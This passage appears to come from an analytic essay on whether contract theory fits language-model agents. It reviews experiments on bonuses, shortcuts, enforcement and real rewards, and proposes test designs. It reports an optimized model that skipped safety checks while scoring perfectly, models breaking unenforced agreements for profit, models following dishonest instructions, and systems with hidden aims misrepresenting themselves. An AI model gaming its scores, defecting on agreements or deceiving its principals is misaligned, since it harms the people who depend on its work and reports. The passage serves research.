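An optimization program called GEPA found the shortcut. GEPA has a model review its past games and scores, then rewrites the model's instructions to raise the score. Muse's success rate rose from 22 to 100 percent, while its rate of checking fell from 51 to 0.3 percent. Opus also reached 100 percent with three sets of instructions. One made it check every time and the other two made it check almost never, so the success rate alone would not have shown whether it was checking.

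At a cost of 0.10, an agent in a successful pair earned 0.55 points if it checked and could earn 1 point with the shortcut. In contract terms, the shortcut is a free action that produces the full output, so Carroll's agent would also take it. The principal loses nothing as long as the pattern holds. Muse's success rate with the rewritten instructions dropped to 12.5 percent when Malenfant made the position of the unsafe option unrelated to its value, and to zero when the lowest-valued option was always the unsafe one. With its original instructions, Muse succeeded 89 and 100 percent of the time in these settings, respectively.

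The experiment only partly tests how agents use unlisted actions. GEPA found the shortcut by comparing scores over many games, whereas Carroll's agent knows all its actions when it receives the offer. The payment rule also stayed the same, so the experiment cannot show whether another contract would have made the shortcut less attractive.

To fix this, Malenfant trained on sets of games that look identical but have different unsafe options, and gave most weight to the worst result in each set. No rule based only on the visible text can win every game in such a set, so the method blocks any shortcut that uses only that text, including ones the designer has not thought of. Muse then checked every time and succeeded in all three settings. It kept checking even when the lowest-valued option was always the unsafe one, though only about 7 percent of those checks led to a better result than it could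 have had without checking.

### Agreements that nobody enforces

Whereas Carroll's principal always pays what the contract promises, *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that must carry out their promises themselves. A customer and a supplier negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language, then carry it out over alternating weeks of payment and production. Prices change at random, and some of the food spoils or gets lost in delivery. The supplier knows more about these risks than the customer does, and only the customer knows its own budget and needs.

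Models broke the agreement with a cooperative partner in 16 to 90 percent of episodes. They did so for extra profit, and about as often even when the contract was easy to keep. Sajja and colleagues calculate what a "rational exploiter" would do, meaning a party that maximizes its own payoff against a partner who honors the contract. Such a party has no reason to keep a promise that nobody enforces, so the breaches are what a self-interested agent would commit. They are a reason to make payment automatic or to have a third party enforce the contract.

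When the prompt told the models not to defect, or described institutions that rewarded keeping agreements, the defection rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, and the models earned significantly less. An agent that only maximizes its own payoff would ignore a direct instruction, because the instruction doesn't change anyone's payoff.

The models also had trouble drafting contracts. In one very unpredictable setting, only three of nine pairs of models agreed on a contract that benefited both sides, and a simple programmed negotiator did better. The models rarely added clauses for unexpected events unless prompted. An AI system that hires other AI systems may therefore have the same difficulty as a human principal in anticipating what could go wrong.

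### Measuring the response to a bonus

Jipu Su proposes a general measure of such responses in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, called incentive elasticity, which is the percentage change in return on investment for each 1 percent change in a given reward or resource. The operator estimates it by changing one reward or resource, such as the bonus, for randomly selected tasks and keeping everything else the same.

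Random assignment is a good way to find out what the change caused. But return on investment, the value of completed tasks divided by their cost, can change without any response from the agent. Moving a task to a better model may raise the return even if neither model responds to rewards. Measuring the agent's effort or choice of action would better show whether it responds to the contract.

Su has estimated these elasticities only in a simulation. Raising the bonus rate by half increased the return by 1.7 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Cutting the agent's authority to act reduced the return by about 75 percent, largely because the agent could no longer complete some tasks. Su wrote the formula that determines how the simulated agent responds to its rewards, so these results are not evidence of how language models respond.

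Su also ran a small experiment with two real models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro. It used 60 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and answering questions about documents, under four conditions, for 240 runs in all. In half the runs, the prompt included the statement that the agent's "bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success."

| Condition | Correct, neutral prompt | Correct, bonus prompt |
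|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek only, one attempt | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Kimi for the more valuable tasks, with more computation and a second attempt if needed | 100% | 100% |

The 3.3-point difference between the prompts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). The extra resources raised the success rate by 10 points with the neutral prompt (p = 0.032) and by about 13 with the bonus prompt (p = 0.008), but they made the work 4.8 times as expensive, assuming Kimi costs four times as much per token.

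The experiment cannot establish Su's conclusion that words alone have no effect. DeepSeek could improve only on the 15 scheduling tasks, because it already solved the others. A bonus might also motivate a model without improving its results, if the model cannot do any better. The prompt did not vary the size of the bonus, and no bonus existed, so the result cannot show how a model would respond to a real one.

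### Following, role-playing and wanting

A model that responds to stated pay may be following an instruction, playing a role or wanting the payment. An experimenter has to change something other than the pay to tell these explanations apart.

Malenfant's prompts told the models to maximize their private payoff, and the prompted models in Sreenivas and Larson's test had a similar instruction. Sol's near-perfect match with the theory could therefore come from following the instruction and doing the arithmetic correctly. An experimenter could test this by keeping the payoffs but removing the instruction, or by telling the model to ignore its pay. If the model then stops responding to pay, whoever writes the instructions decides whether the contract has any effect.

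Models may also do what the principal wants without any reward. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports experiments in which people and language models received instructions for a die-rolling task and a tax game. The people could earn a bonus for doing what the instructions intended, but the models, which included GPT-4, were still significantly more willing than the people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. A model's hard work under a contract is therefore weak evidence that the contract caused it, unless the experimenter also tests the model without pay.

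A model told that it is a supplier may imitate the suppliers in texts it has read, including by breaking a contract when that is profitable. If so, its behavior should change if the experimenter calls it a charity volunteer instead and keeps the payoffs the same. Hadfield and Koh's point about models repeating the economics they have read applies here too, so a new game with unfamiliar terms would be a better test than one from a textbook.

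Developers can also train a model to respond to payoffs. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* describes a method that calculates what a purely self-interested or a moral agent would choose in various games, then trains a model on those choices. A provider could use this method to make a system respond to payoffs as contract theory assumes. That behavior would no longer depend on the prompt, but it might not extend beyond games like those the system was trained on.

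In the sense relevant to contract theory, a model wants a payment if it gives up something else to get it, without being instructed to and whatever role it is given. It should also give up more for a larger payment and nothing for one it knows is fictional. None of these experiments tests all of these conditions.

Malenfant's results are better evidence that some models prefer safe outcomes than that any of them values points. Fable and Opus often gave up points to protect a teammate, although they were instructed to maximize points. In Carroll's terms, helping had a private benefit for them, one that the principal would welcome in this case. But the points had no use outside the game, so the models gave up nothing of value, and they may have been following a habit from safety training.

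Højmark and colleagues avoided part of this problem by not stating the reward in the prompt, but their results do not show whether a model seeks the reward for its own sake.

### Offering a model something real

Su writes that "we cannot pay a language model," and none of the experiments above gave a model anything it could keep or spend. An experimenter could still offer a real reward, such as a donation to a cause the model chooses.

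A test of whether a model cares where the money goes would need to compare real and fictional offers. Suppose a model can do a tedious job that leads to a donation, or an easier one that doesn't. The experimenter could vary the donation between $1 and $1,000, tell the model truthfully in half the runs that the money is imaginary, and pay every real donation. If the model took the tedious job equally often in both halves, the money would not explain its choice. If it took that job more often when the money was real, and more often for larger real donations, this would be evidence that it cared where the money went.

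The model would also have to believe the offer. Experimenters have offered models many invented rewards, and a real offer can look exactly like an invented one. A model that ignored both kinds of offer might distrust the experimenter rather than lack interest in the money. A public record of donations could help, but only if the model could check it. Results from a cooperative model might not apply to the systems that Redwood Research proposes to pay, because a system with hidden aims could have reason to misrepresent what it would accept.

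### A test of shares and pass marks

Carroll's theorem compares forms of payment when the agent has options the principal does not know about. None of these experiments varies the form of payment while the model has such options, but the running example suggests one that would.

The experimenter describes one method for doing a job. It costs the model 25 points and is equally likely to produce 200 or nothing. In some runs the experimenter offers the model a 0.3 share of the output, and in the others 60 points for any output of at least 100. Both contracts pay the same on average for this method. The working files also contain a second method, which costs nothing and which the experimenter leaves out of the prompt. In some runs the second method has a one in ten chance of producing 100 and otherwise produces nothing, while in the rest it always produces 20.

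| Free alternative | Model's payoff, share | Principal keeps, share | Model's payoff, pass mark | Principal keeps, pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces 100 one time in ten | 5 from described action, 3 from alternative | 70 | 5 from described action, 6 from alternative | 4 |
| Always produces 20 | 5 from described action, 6 from alternative | 14 | 5 from described action, 0 from alternative | 70 |

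The principal's payoffs assume that the model finds the alternative and takes whichever action pays it more. Each contract fails against a different alternative, but the principal's worse payoff is 14 under the share and 4 under the pass mark. The pass mark could do better on average if the second kind of alternative were more common.

The experimenter could make the cost more real by deducting it from a computation budget that the model needs for later jobs. Some runs should offer no pay, to measure how much the model does without it, and some should leave out any instruction to maximize pay. Varying the share would show the level at which the model switches, and whether a small share can reduce effort, as it did for Opus. If about half the runs in one condition end in a switch, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points takes about 390 runs per condition at the usual statistical standards.

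Even this design tests only alternatives that the experimenter has thought of. Someone who doesn't know the contracts could plant the alternatives instead, or the model could work in an open environment and find its own. The experimenter would then have to measure the true value of work produced by unforeseen methods, and might need people to inspect it.
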